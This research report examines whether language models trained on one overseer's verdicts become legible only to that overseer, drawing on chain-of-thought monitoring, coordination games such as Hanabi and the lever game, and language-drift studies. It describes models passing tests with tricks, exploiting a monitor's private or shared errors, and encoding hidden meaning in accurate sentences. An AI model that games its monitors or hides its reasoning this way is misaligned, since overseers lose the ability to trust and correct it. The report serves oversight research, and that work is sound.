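# When AI models learn to be understood by only one overseer

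## Overseers, legible reasoning and fitting to one reader

Developers of large language models use other models to read, score and check much of what their systems write. An overseer is any person or model that does this work. When developers train a model on an overseer's verdicts, the model changes to suit those verdicts. Developers hope this makes the model easier for everyone to understand, but it may become easier only for that overseer to understand, or more likely to win the overseer's approval without becoming any clearer.

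Suppose a strong model repairs software and writes out its reasoning as it works. A smaller model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether each repair is honest or a trick to pass the tests. The developers reward the strong model for every repair the monitor accepts, and the acceptance rate rises from 60 to 95 per cent during training. They then give the transcripts to a second monitor, which was built by another company and was not used in the training. The second monitor distinguishes honest repairs from tricks no better than it did with transcripts from before the training.

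Most parts of this example already exist. OpenAI has described a monitor that flags a coding agent's attempts to subvert the unit tests (small automatic checks) that its program is supposed to pass. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model for solutions to school mathematics problems that were correct and that a smaller model also found convincing. The example adds the second monitor, without which the developers would have only a rising acceptance rate to judge by.

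### How a score becomes a habit

A monitor looks for misbehaviour, often by reading a model's reasoning. A judge scores the quality of outputs, and its score serves as the reward during training. A verifier decides whether a proposed solution is correct. People can do any of these jobs.

An overseer that only monitors a model doesn't change it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring, in which the monitor flags a suspicious response and the developer can then block it, substitute a safer action or look more closely. If the overseer's score is part of the reward, however, it affects what the model learns.

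In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes many attempts at a task, and the overseer scores each one. Researchers call this model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the choices in high-scoring attempts slightly more likely and those in low-scoring attempts slightly less likely. Over many rounds, whatever tends to accompany a high score becomes more common in the policy's outputs. The algorithm uses only the score, not the reason for it. If a clear explanation and a stock phrase both appear more often in accepted repairs, both become more common. If the phrase alone is enough for a repair to be accepted, the policy can drop the explanation without losing reward.

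Kirchner and colleagues define a reward for models whose task is to be helpful. Any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, and among correct solutions, those that the verifier finds more convincing earn more. So once the model solves most problems correctly, much of the reward it can still gain depends on how convincing the verifier finds its solutions.

### The chain of thought

An overseer often reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Reasoning models do part of their computation through this text. Korbak and colleagues trace this to the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. As the network produces each token (a word or part of a word), information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model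 writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

Newer designs may weaken that argument. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

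Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has to write out its reasoning could still use tokens whose meanings people can't decode. They expect readable reasoning by default because models first learn from human text and tend to keep using language as people do. Later training can weaken or strengthen that tendency, depending largely on what is rewarded. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training changes the chain of thought only as far as the change helps the model reach a rewarded answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching such an answer.

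A developer who scores a model's reasoning puts direct pressure on it. Training the answers to please a judge may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. Developers can even expose reasoning to an overseer's scores by accident, and this has already happened in frontier training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind.

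### Legible to whom?

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning and tell whether it is right. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers have chosen different readers. Some ask whether a person can follow the text, and either recruit people or have a capable model estimate the answer. Kirchner and colleagues ask whether a weak verifier can check it. Roytburg and colleagues propose giving a weaker model the opening part of a chain of thought and testing whether it can finish the problem.

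These definitions can lead to different judgments of the same text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 for the person who asked the question, and separately score coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked in English about the hypotenuse of a triangle and works through the problem completely and correctly in German. The text gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, although someone who reads German could have followed it easily. Emmons and colleagues say that monitorability depends on the monitor, and OpenAI calls it "a two-sided property" of the monitor and the agent.

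Legible reasoning need not be faithful, meaning that it need not match the computation that produced the answer. A model can write a clear justification for a conclusion it reached some other way. Legibility also requires more than acceptance. Kirchner and colleagues consider a solution-writing model legible to a verifier if the verifier accepts its correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect solutions from similar models that try to deceive it (soundness). A verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness but no soundness, so an acceptance rate alone does not distinguish it from a good verifier.

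### What a rising score can hide

In the software case, the first monitor's acceptance rate is ideally rising because the model now does honest work and explains it better, which should benefit any competent reader. The rise could also come from an arbitrary convention, from one overseer's private errors or from errors that many overseers share. This report uses these terms as working labels.

A convention is a way of acting or speaking that works because both sides expect it, even though another way would have worked just as well. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of driving on the left or the right. The repair model might come to write "mirror" instead of "I checked that the old and new versions give the same output", and the first monitor might understand the word to mean exactly that. The first monitor would then follow the reasoning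 and reach sound verdicts. The second monitor wouldn't know what "mirror" meant, but a short glossary might let it understand the reasoning as well as the first.

A private error is a mistake that one overseer makes and others do not. Suppose the first monitor accepts nearly any repair whose reasoning quotes the bug report at length. Attempts with long quotations score well, so the model learns to quote more, even if nobody intends it to exploit the monitor. The first monitor then accepts more repairs, both honest ones and tricks. A glossary would not help the second monitor, because the quotations have no further meaning to explain. The second monitor is right to reject the tricks, and the error shows up as disagreement between the two monitors.

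Adding more overseers helps only to the extent that they don't share the same errors, and shared errors are harder to detect. For example, both monitors and a hurried engineer might trust a calm closing paragraph that reports that every test passed. The model would then learn to write that paragraph whether or not it was true. The second monitor's acceptance rate would rise along with the first's, and a developer who compared only the two rates would conclude that the reasoning had become clearer to everyone. Running the tests again could reveal the error, because that check doesn't rely on another reader's opinion.

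Kirchner and colleagues think it is unrealistic to require any verifier, model or human, to be perfectly robust, so the verifier will usually have some errors that training can exploit. For a related reason, Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their legibility scores. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

These cases can overlap, and one training run can contain all of them. A convention can also turn into an error. The first monitor is right to rely on "mirror" as long as the model reliably does a real check before writing it. But once the monitor relies on the word, the model can get the same acceptance by writing "mirror" and skipping the check.

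### Frozen and co-trained overseers

It also matters whether the overseer changes during training. With a frozen overseer, only the model adapts. Research on cooperative agents often uses frozen partners. *PopGen* (2026), for example, generates varied practice partners and keeps them fixed while the learning agent trains. A co-trained overseer learns alongside the model, so both adapt. Kirchner and colleagues keep their verifier fixed while the solution-writing model trains against it, then train the verifier again at the start of the next round on solutions from earlier rounds.

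A frozen overseer cannot learn a new code, so any convention the model settles on must be one the overseer could already read. If the overseer is a language model, that probably means ordinary language plus some quirks. However, the overseer's errors also stay fixed, and the model has plenty of time to find them during a long training run.

Under co-training, a model and its overseer can gradually develop a code that neither would have understood at the start. The same can happen in self-play, where agents learn by working with copies of themselves. What the overseer learns from affects whether it corrects its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues train their verifier on problems with known answers, so in each round it can unlearn mistakes that earlier solutions exploited. An overseer that learned only to agree with the model would have no such correction, and its mistakes could grow.

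### Why a second reader matters

A monitor is itself a model, and developers eventually replace it with a newer or cheaper one. If the policy has fitted itself to the old monitor, the new one will face either an unfamiliar dialect or habits that only the old one let through. Outside evaluators face the same problem from the start. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified third parties access to raw chains of thought, and they note that several developers have already given such access, under agreed terms, to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Such access is less useful if only the developer's own monitor can understand the text.

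When a monitor raises an alarm, someone may need to read the reasoning and decide whether to stop the system, and that person has usually had no part in training it. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on a case of misaligned agent activity that included "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. They also report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. None of this shows that the models had fitted themselves to particular overseers. A model that needs less written reasoning would also be harder to monitor, and OpenAI says that Astra can do many more tasks without any.

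Some readers of a model's reasoning do not exist yet. An investigator may return to old transcripts with new tools, and a model that stays in use for a long time may end up working under systems its developers never planned for. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) made the same point in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* about software agents that different groups write at different times, without knowing that the agents will one day have to cooperate. They recalled the Y2K bug, when companies brought COBOL programmers out of retirement to repair vital programs that had become black boxes to their users.

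### Research on unfamiliar partners

Researchers worried about agents fitting to one partner before language models reasoned in text. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) compares the problem to overfitting in ordinary machine learning. Just as a single agent can overfit to its environment, agents in a group can "co-adapt with and overfit to their training partners".

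Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that can cooperate with partners from separate training runs without practising together or agreeing on conventions beforehand. Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must later meet, as rival firms' self-driving cars do on the road.

Ad hoc teamwork, which Stone and colleagues posed as a challenge, is the broader problem of building a single agent that can work with teammates it has never met and cannot change. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all agents receive the same reward, whereas teammates in general may have their own goals as long as these do not conflict with the common task.

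Population-based training originally meant training many models in parallel and letting the weaker ones copy the weights and settings of the stronger (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, 2017). In coordination research, it now usually means building a diverse population of simulated partners, then training one agent to respond well to all of them, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes.

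*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) has since applied the ad hoc approach to language models that must work together in plain language without shared training. The approach suits overseers less well. In zero-shot coordination, both sides earn the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other, and a failure between two capable agents is typically a clash of conventions. A policy rewarded for approval, however, gains whenever the overseer approves, including when the overseer is wrong. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from games between cooperating agents about how private conventions form, but much less about how a model comes to exploit a reader's mistakes.

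## How agents trained together form private conventions

Private conventions are easiest to see in small cooperative games, because researchers can list the possible ways of playing and calculate how much a mismatch lowers the score. Most of the agents in these games are small neural networks that were not trained on human language, so any code two of them share must come from the game and their training.

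### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strangers who face the same ten levers. Each pulls one lever without seeing or hearing the other. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are unlabeled, so none is the obvious choice. The players can only guess, so they match one time in ten and their expected score is 0.1.

Now suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9, while the other nine still give 1. In self-play, two agents train together over many rounds, at first pulling levers at random. Eventually they both happen to pull, say, the fourth lever, and training makes each slightly more likely to pull it again. This makes another match on that lever more likely, and the preference grows until both agents pull it every time and score 1. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on the ninth lever through the same process.

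When an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, each has settled on one of nine equally good levers. They have a 1/9 chance of having settled on the same one, so their expected score is about 0.11. If both had settled on the odd lever, they would score 0.9 every time. Strangers therefore do about eight times better with the odd lever, and should prefer it even if it paid only 0.12. Self-play still avoids it, because a pair that practises together can always get 1 from one of the other levers. In 30 training runs, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with the other agents.

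The odd lever is safe only if both sides choose it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, consider an agent trained to do as well as possible with a group of self-play agents. It would never pull the odd lever, because none of them do, so it would pick at random among the other nine and score 0.11 on average. A monitor introduced after a model's training is in a similar position, since it has to work with whatever habits the model already has.

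### Self-play and cross-play

Each training run produces a pair of policies, $\pi^1$ for the first player and $\pi^2$ for the second. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the score they reach together on average. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest such score:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

Nothing in this formula refers to anyone outside the pair, so training puts no cost on a code that only two agents know. To expose such a code, researchers take pairs A and B from separate runs and swap their partners. The cross-play score is the average over the two mixed teams:

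$$\mathrm{XP}(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2) \right]$$

The usual measure of private convention is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the lever game, this gap is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

The separate runs normally differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. Real designers would also write different code. To test whether different code matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 11 working versions of one training method for a coordination benchmark called Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, but the test covered one game and all the versions came from one team.

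### How other-play works

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its parts that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever would change the payoffs.

The designer first gives the algorithm a list of the symmetries. At the start of each practice game, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each agent separately. Both agents then play through their own relabelling, so that when both choose "lever four", one may really pull the seventh lever and the other the second. The learning itself goes on as in ordinary self-play. Write $\Phi$ for the set of symmetries and $|\Phi|$ for how many it contains. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average score over all of them:

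$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

An agent that always pulls "lever four" now matches its partner only one time in nine, even during training. Preferring the fourth lever to the seventh brings no extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Relabelling never changes which lever is the odd one, so two agents that both pull it still get 0.9. If both agents pull the odd lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pick one of the other nine, their expected reward is $0.9q^2 + (1-q)^2/9$, which is highest when $q = 1$. Training therefore favours always pulling the odd lever, a choice that agents trained separately could also reach.

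The method requires the designers on both sides to agree to use it, and somebody must know the symmetries beforehand. The symmetries are easy to find with levers, but finding them in a complicated game can be a hard computational problem.

### Hanabi with machine and human partners

Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of tokens to give hints about the colour or rank of a partner's cards. They try to build a stack for each of the five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect game scores 25. The game ends if the team plays three cards out of order. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them.

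The baseline was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method at the time. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each card was playable. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents with different seeds and network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
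| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but were nearly useless when paired with separately trained SAD agents. In one mismatched team, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Other-play removed much of this mismatch while barely lowering self-play scores. The auxiliary task helped about as much, although it had nothing to do with relabelling. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards.

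The researchers also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, and was told nothing about either. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

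The self-play agent in this human test had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. By the usual measure it had few private conventions, yet people did badly with it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for agents trained with other-play, which averaged 21.77 in cross-play but only 8.55 with a bot trained to imitate human players. Agents trained by the same method can evidently share habits that other partners don't know. A developer who tests a model's reasoning on a close relative of the training monitor could be falsely reassured in the same way.

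### What relabelling leaves behind

Other-play removes only conventions that change when the labels change. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule, so other-play doesn't remove it, even though no newcomer would guess it.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to prevent such codes, by separating convention from what it calls grounded information. If a partner reveals that a card is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. If the pair has agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this", but only to them. In off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a random player had made them, so the moves carry no meaning beyond what the rules guarantee. It still plans ahead assuming that both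 players will act sensibly. Agents trained this way scored 20.92 in Hanabi without any conventions. The best self-play pairs reach about 24, so most of a good score doesn't depend on a code.

Treutlein and colleagues found a different weakness in other-play when they formalized the problem. They defined a game in which each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same task, trains agents on it and then has to coordinate with the others. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was the best possible method for this, but they assumed that its objective has a single best solution, and sometimes it has several.

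Treutlein and colleagues' example uses two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1 and a miss loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other pulled. Because the levers can be relabelled, both players have to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both plans work equally well under every relabelling. Two players with the same plan average 0.5 points, because the first round averages zero and half the time leads to a guaranteed point in the second. A player who repeats and a player who switches always miss after a match, so together they average −0.5. Other-play doesn't favour either plan, and in their experiments separate runs learned different ones. They suggest that this may also explain why plain other-play still scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play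 in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-break. Each designer trains up to 32 candidates and keeps the one that ranks highest on a shared scoring function, which in the experiments was a neural network with random weights generated from an agreed seed. They proved that this solves the formal problem, but concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary ranking have only moved the convention to an earlier stage. They would let designers share general ideas about learning but no seeds, parameters or code, and they admit that they can't state this boundary precisely.

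Without arbitrary conventions, agents may also have too little to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two agents that must pick the same card from a set of equivalent ones. Self-play agents commit to arbitrary choices, while other-play agents have no signal to guide their choice. The proposed method lets each agent see where the other directs its attention, which a new partner can observe without knowing any private convention.

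### Learned symmetries and more random training

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, dropped the requirement to know the symmetries in advance. Their algorithm searches for relabellings that turn one high-scoring policy into another, even if the game then unfolds differently. These include every ordinary symmetry and many looser equivalences. In Hanabi, their self-play baseline scored 4.02 in cross-play, and other-play with all 120 reshufflings of the colours raised that to 8.61. Other-play with just 11 learned relabellings reached 21.64, with almost no loss in self-play. The method still fails in the game with two levers and two rounds.

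It also helped much less in OvercookedV2, a harder game that simulates a kitchen. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between them shrank mainly because the agents played much worse with their own partners.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler change, giving agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training. A large enough bonus makes an early accidental preference for one lever fade before it grows into a fixed habit. The researchers proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that all runs then reach the same solution. In Hanabi, a standard self-play algorithm with a high bonus came close to perfect cross-play and beat the earlier specialised methods. Muglich and colleagues' baseline, which scored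 4.02, used the same basic algorithm. In Yokai, however, agents needed so much randomness for all runs to agree that they played very badly.

Some self-play agents never develop private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate training runs got nearly the same results in cross-play as in self-play. Training together makes private conventions possible, but how far they develop depends on the task and the training settings.

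### Overcooked and the gap that persists

A low cross-play score does not always mean that agents have formed a convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal. Bob sees the bulb and could always identify the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with new Alices, because they had seen only the few bulbs that their own partner used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every Alice.

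In the original Overcooked, a popular test in which two cooks share a kitchen, self-play agents did worse with new partners mostly because they met unfamiliar situations, rather than because their conventions clashed. In one layout, they scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with others. Gessler and colleagues then started practice games from a wider range of situations, and the score with other partners rose to 140, even though no agent had trained with a partner from another run.

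OvercookedV2 is designed so that wider experience is not enough for agents to work well with unfamiliar partners. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which dish to make. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both but loses points, or can signal without losing points, for example by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Self-play agents learn to signal without the button. In the simplest of these layouts, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others, with points lost for wrong dishes. More varied starting situations raised the score with other partners to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. An agent trained with a population of partners did best, at 46, but this was still far below 154, and it scored only 64 in self-play.

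A second monitor may misread a model's reasoning because it has never encountered that style of writing, in which case more varied training should help. Or the text may contain a code that nobody could work out without a key.

### Overseers that cannot adapt

In the lever game, a convention forms because both players drift towards the same lever. A frozen overseer can't drift, but if it already has a habit, like pulling the fourth lever, the model will learn to match it. A second monitor that pulls the ninth lever will then coordinate with the model no better than if the model and the first monitor had developed the habit together.

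Cui and colleagues' experiments show this one-sided fitting in Hanabi. They trained a series of agents, the first to play with a random partner and each later one to play with the agent before it. When they froze each agent before training the next, the fifth agent scored 22.77 with the partner it had trained with and 17.04 with fourth agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the familiar partner and in about 20% with the unfamiliar ones, though the second figure varied widely between runs. When they trained all the agents at once, so that each partner kept changing, the two scores were almost equal.

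The lever game's account of how two learners build a code from nothing therefore does not apply to a frozen overseer. The warning about cross-play still applies, because a model can fit itself to one fixed reader, and tests with only that reader will not reveal this.

### Partners that already share a language

Other-play assumes that the levers have no labels, whereas language consists of labels. A model trained on human text has already learned what "I ran the tests" means, so it doesn't pick a meaning at random. The figure of one in nine therefore doesn't carry over to language models, because two of them will usually understand an ordinary sentence in the same way. They can still settle on different conventions where ordinary language leaves the choice open.

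*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested how models coordinate without training their weights. In the main game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off for free, but the players have not agreed on what the light means. Gemini 3 Pro decided that "on" meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant dog and called this the natural convention. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time. When it was told that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to tell which one it had seen.

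More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Shared meaning helped in other games. In one where players had to connect hints with matching features, language models did about as well as people and used similar reasoning. But meaning can also suggest a competing solution. When models wrote programs to play a game in which one lever gave a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow, some chose the lever with the higher reward and others chose the one with the arrow. In the cat-and-dog game, a short written rule against arbitrary conventions made agents consistently remove the wall.

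A shared language therefore makes a wholly private code much less likely at the start of training. It does not determine the small choices that ordinary usage leaves open, and a model may or may not keep following it while training for one listener.

Human readers have their own conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each card played in Hanabi should fail if players relied only on what the rules guarantee, then compared this with how often it did. Among players on a site whose community teaches a system of conventions, the failure rate was 26.2 percentage points lower than predicted. For the most convention-dependent agents in the comparison, which were trained by repeated off-belief learning, it was 21.7 points lower. Much of the human advantage came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one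 they touched. Experienced people may understand each other well for reasons a newcomer can't see, so reasoning that satisfies one group of expert readers may still be obscure to others.

### Partners with different interests

The case for other-play depends on both players receiving the same score, whereas a model rewarded for approval can gain from its overseer's mistakes.

Suppose that each of several monitors has its own weakness, such as a bias toward long quotations or a certain phrase. Like the nine better levers, each weakness is worth exploiting with one partner but worth little with the others, so training against a changing set of monitors should make these weaknesses less rewarding to exploit. A weakness that all the monitors share is like the odd lever, because it works with everyone. A method that rewards whatever succeeds across partners could therefore teach the model to exploit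 it. Other-play cannot distinguish an honest explanation from a trick that fools every monitor.

In Hanabi, the rules determine the score, so two players can't raise it just by agreeing with each other. When the score is an overseer's verdict, cross-play scores can be high because both overseers make the same mistake. Swapping overseers can therefore reveal a private code or one overseer's error, but not an error both overseers share.

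When interests differ, grounded information is the most reliable kind. If the rules of a game reveal that a card is green, it is green whatever the motives of the player who revealed it. Likewise, a test result that the overseer can reproduce is more reliable than a sentence saying that the tests passed. Providing grounded information usually takes more effort, as removing the wall does, and a model can still gain by choosing which results to show.

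## How language drifts towards one listener and what holds it in place

A model that starts out writing ordinary English can stop doing so in later training, which researchers call language drift. Training rewards success at some task, and because the model can succeed without ordinary usage, its grammar and word meanings move away from what other readers would understand. The clearest measurements, from 2019 and 2020, come from small networks far weaker than today's language models.

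Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used human translations to train one network to translate French captions into English and another to translate English into German. They then trained the two together, rewarding the first network when its English led the second to the right German. Nothing in this joint training checked the English itself. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English's fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

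One pair of networks came to use "punk" for "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child", though no training text linked the two. In the published examples, the German still came out correctly as "kind". The drift added little to the quality of the German. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network, so that its English could not change, and trained only the second, the German scored 22.4, so about three quarters of the improvement was possible without any drift.

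### The image-guessing game

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, added human listeners. In their game, a speaker and a listener see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a short message, and the listener picks a picture. Both earn a reward if the listener is right and a penalty if not. Guessing succeeds half the time. The pictures came from a set of 10,000 computer-made scenes with about six human captions each. The harder test used 1,000 pairs of similar scenes.

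The researchers compared three kinds of listener. A co-trained listener learned alongside the speaker. A fixed listener was trained beforehand on human captions chosen to tell the two pictures apart, and didn't change after that. The third was people, who gave 400 answers for each speaker. Plain English was good enough for the task, since people found the target in 97% of the hard pairs when the human caption was picked to distinguish the pictures, compared with 81% when it was picked at random.

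The speakers differed in how they had learned to talk. One began with no language and had only the reward to go on. Another was an ordinary captioning model, trained on human captions and never on the game. The rest started from human captions and also learned from the reward, in ways described below. These are their success rates on the hard pairs:

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Fixed listener | People |
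|---|---|---|---|
| Invented language, reward only | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captioning model, no reward | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model retrained on the reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reward plus continued training on captions | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Choosing among the original model's sentences, direct scoring | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
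| Choosing among the original model's sentences, with a model of the listener | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The listener trained with the invented language understood it almost perfectly, but people scored no better than chance, which is the same problem as in the lever game. The retrained captioning model is closer to a language model because it began with English. Training raised its score with its own partner from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered its score with people from 0.78 to 0.62. A developer who looked only at scores with the co-trained listener would have picked the speaker that used the invented language as the best.

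The fixed listener was a much better guide to how well people did. It served as a held-out overseer because it had played no part in training these speakers, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that its results significantly predicted people's.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divided language drift into three types. Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. After retraining on the reward alone, the captioning model produced messages like "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. A separate language model can detect this because it assigns such strings very low probability. The average log probability of a message fell from about −9 to −442 after retraining.

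In semantic drift, a sentence may be grammatical, but its words no longer fit what they describe. One speaker used "tree" for the ground, much as Lee and colleagues' network used "punk" for a child. Detecting this drift automatically requires some way to compare the message with what it describes, such as a model that estimates how probable the message is given the picture, or human captions of the picture.

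Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the speaker's co-trained listener interprets a message and how a person does. Lazaridou and colleagues considered it the most severe of the three kinds of drift and the hardest to measure, since measuring it requires knowing how people would interpret the message. As a rough measure, they subtracted people's success rate from the co-trained listener's. For most of their speakers, however, all three kinds of drift could have contributed to that difference.

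### True sentences with a private meaning

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers took away the speaker's ability to write. It could only choose among the captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and described the picture correctly. They then varied how much of the two agents the reward could change:

| Parts trained on the reward | Co-trained listener | People |
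|---|---|---|
| The component that chooses a caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| That component and the speaker's vision network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That component and both agents' vision networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more of the agents were trained, the co-trained listener improved and people got worse. People started four points ahead of the listener and ended eight points behind, even though they were reading captions written by other people.

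In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so people could only guess, yet the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the target picture had darker pixels, but they did not establish which. Such a private rule needs no new words. If the speaker mentions the hat only when the target is the darker picture, a listener trained alongside it can learn to choose the darker picture whenever the hat is mentioned.

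The effect was small, since people still found the target 88% of the time. But checking each sentence for grammar and truth would have found no problem. The same could happen in a chain of thought. A model might mention edge cases before honest fixes and coding style before tricks. Every remark would be accurate, but only an overseer that had learned the pattern would know what the remarks signalled.

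### When the listener stays fixed

Two agents can build such a pact only if both of them learn. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four of the speakers with the fixed listener supplying the reward. Each cell below gives the fixed listener's success rate and then people's:

| Speaker | Reward from a co-trained listener | Reward from the fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
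| Continued training on captions | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.68 |
| Choosing among sentences, direct scoring | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.86 |
| Choosing among sentences, with a model of the listener | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.87 |

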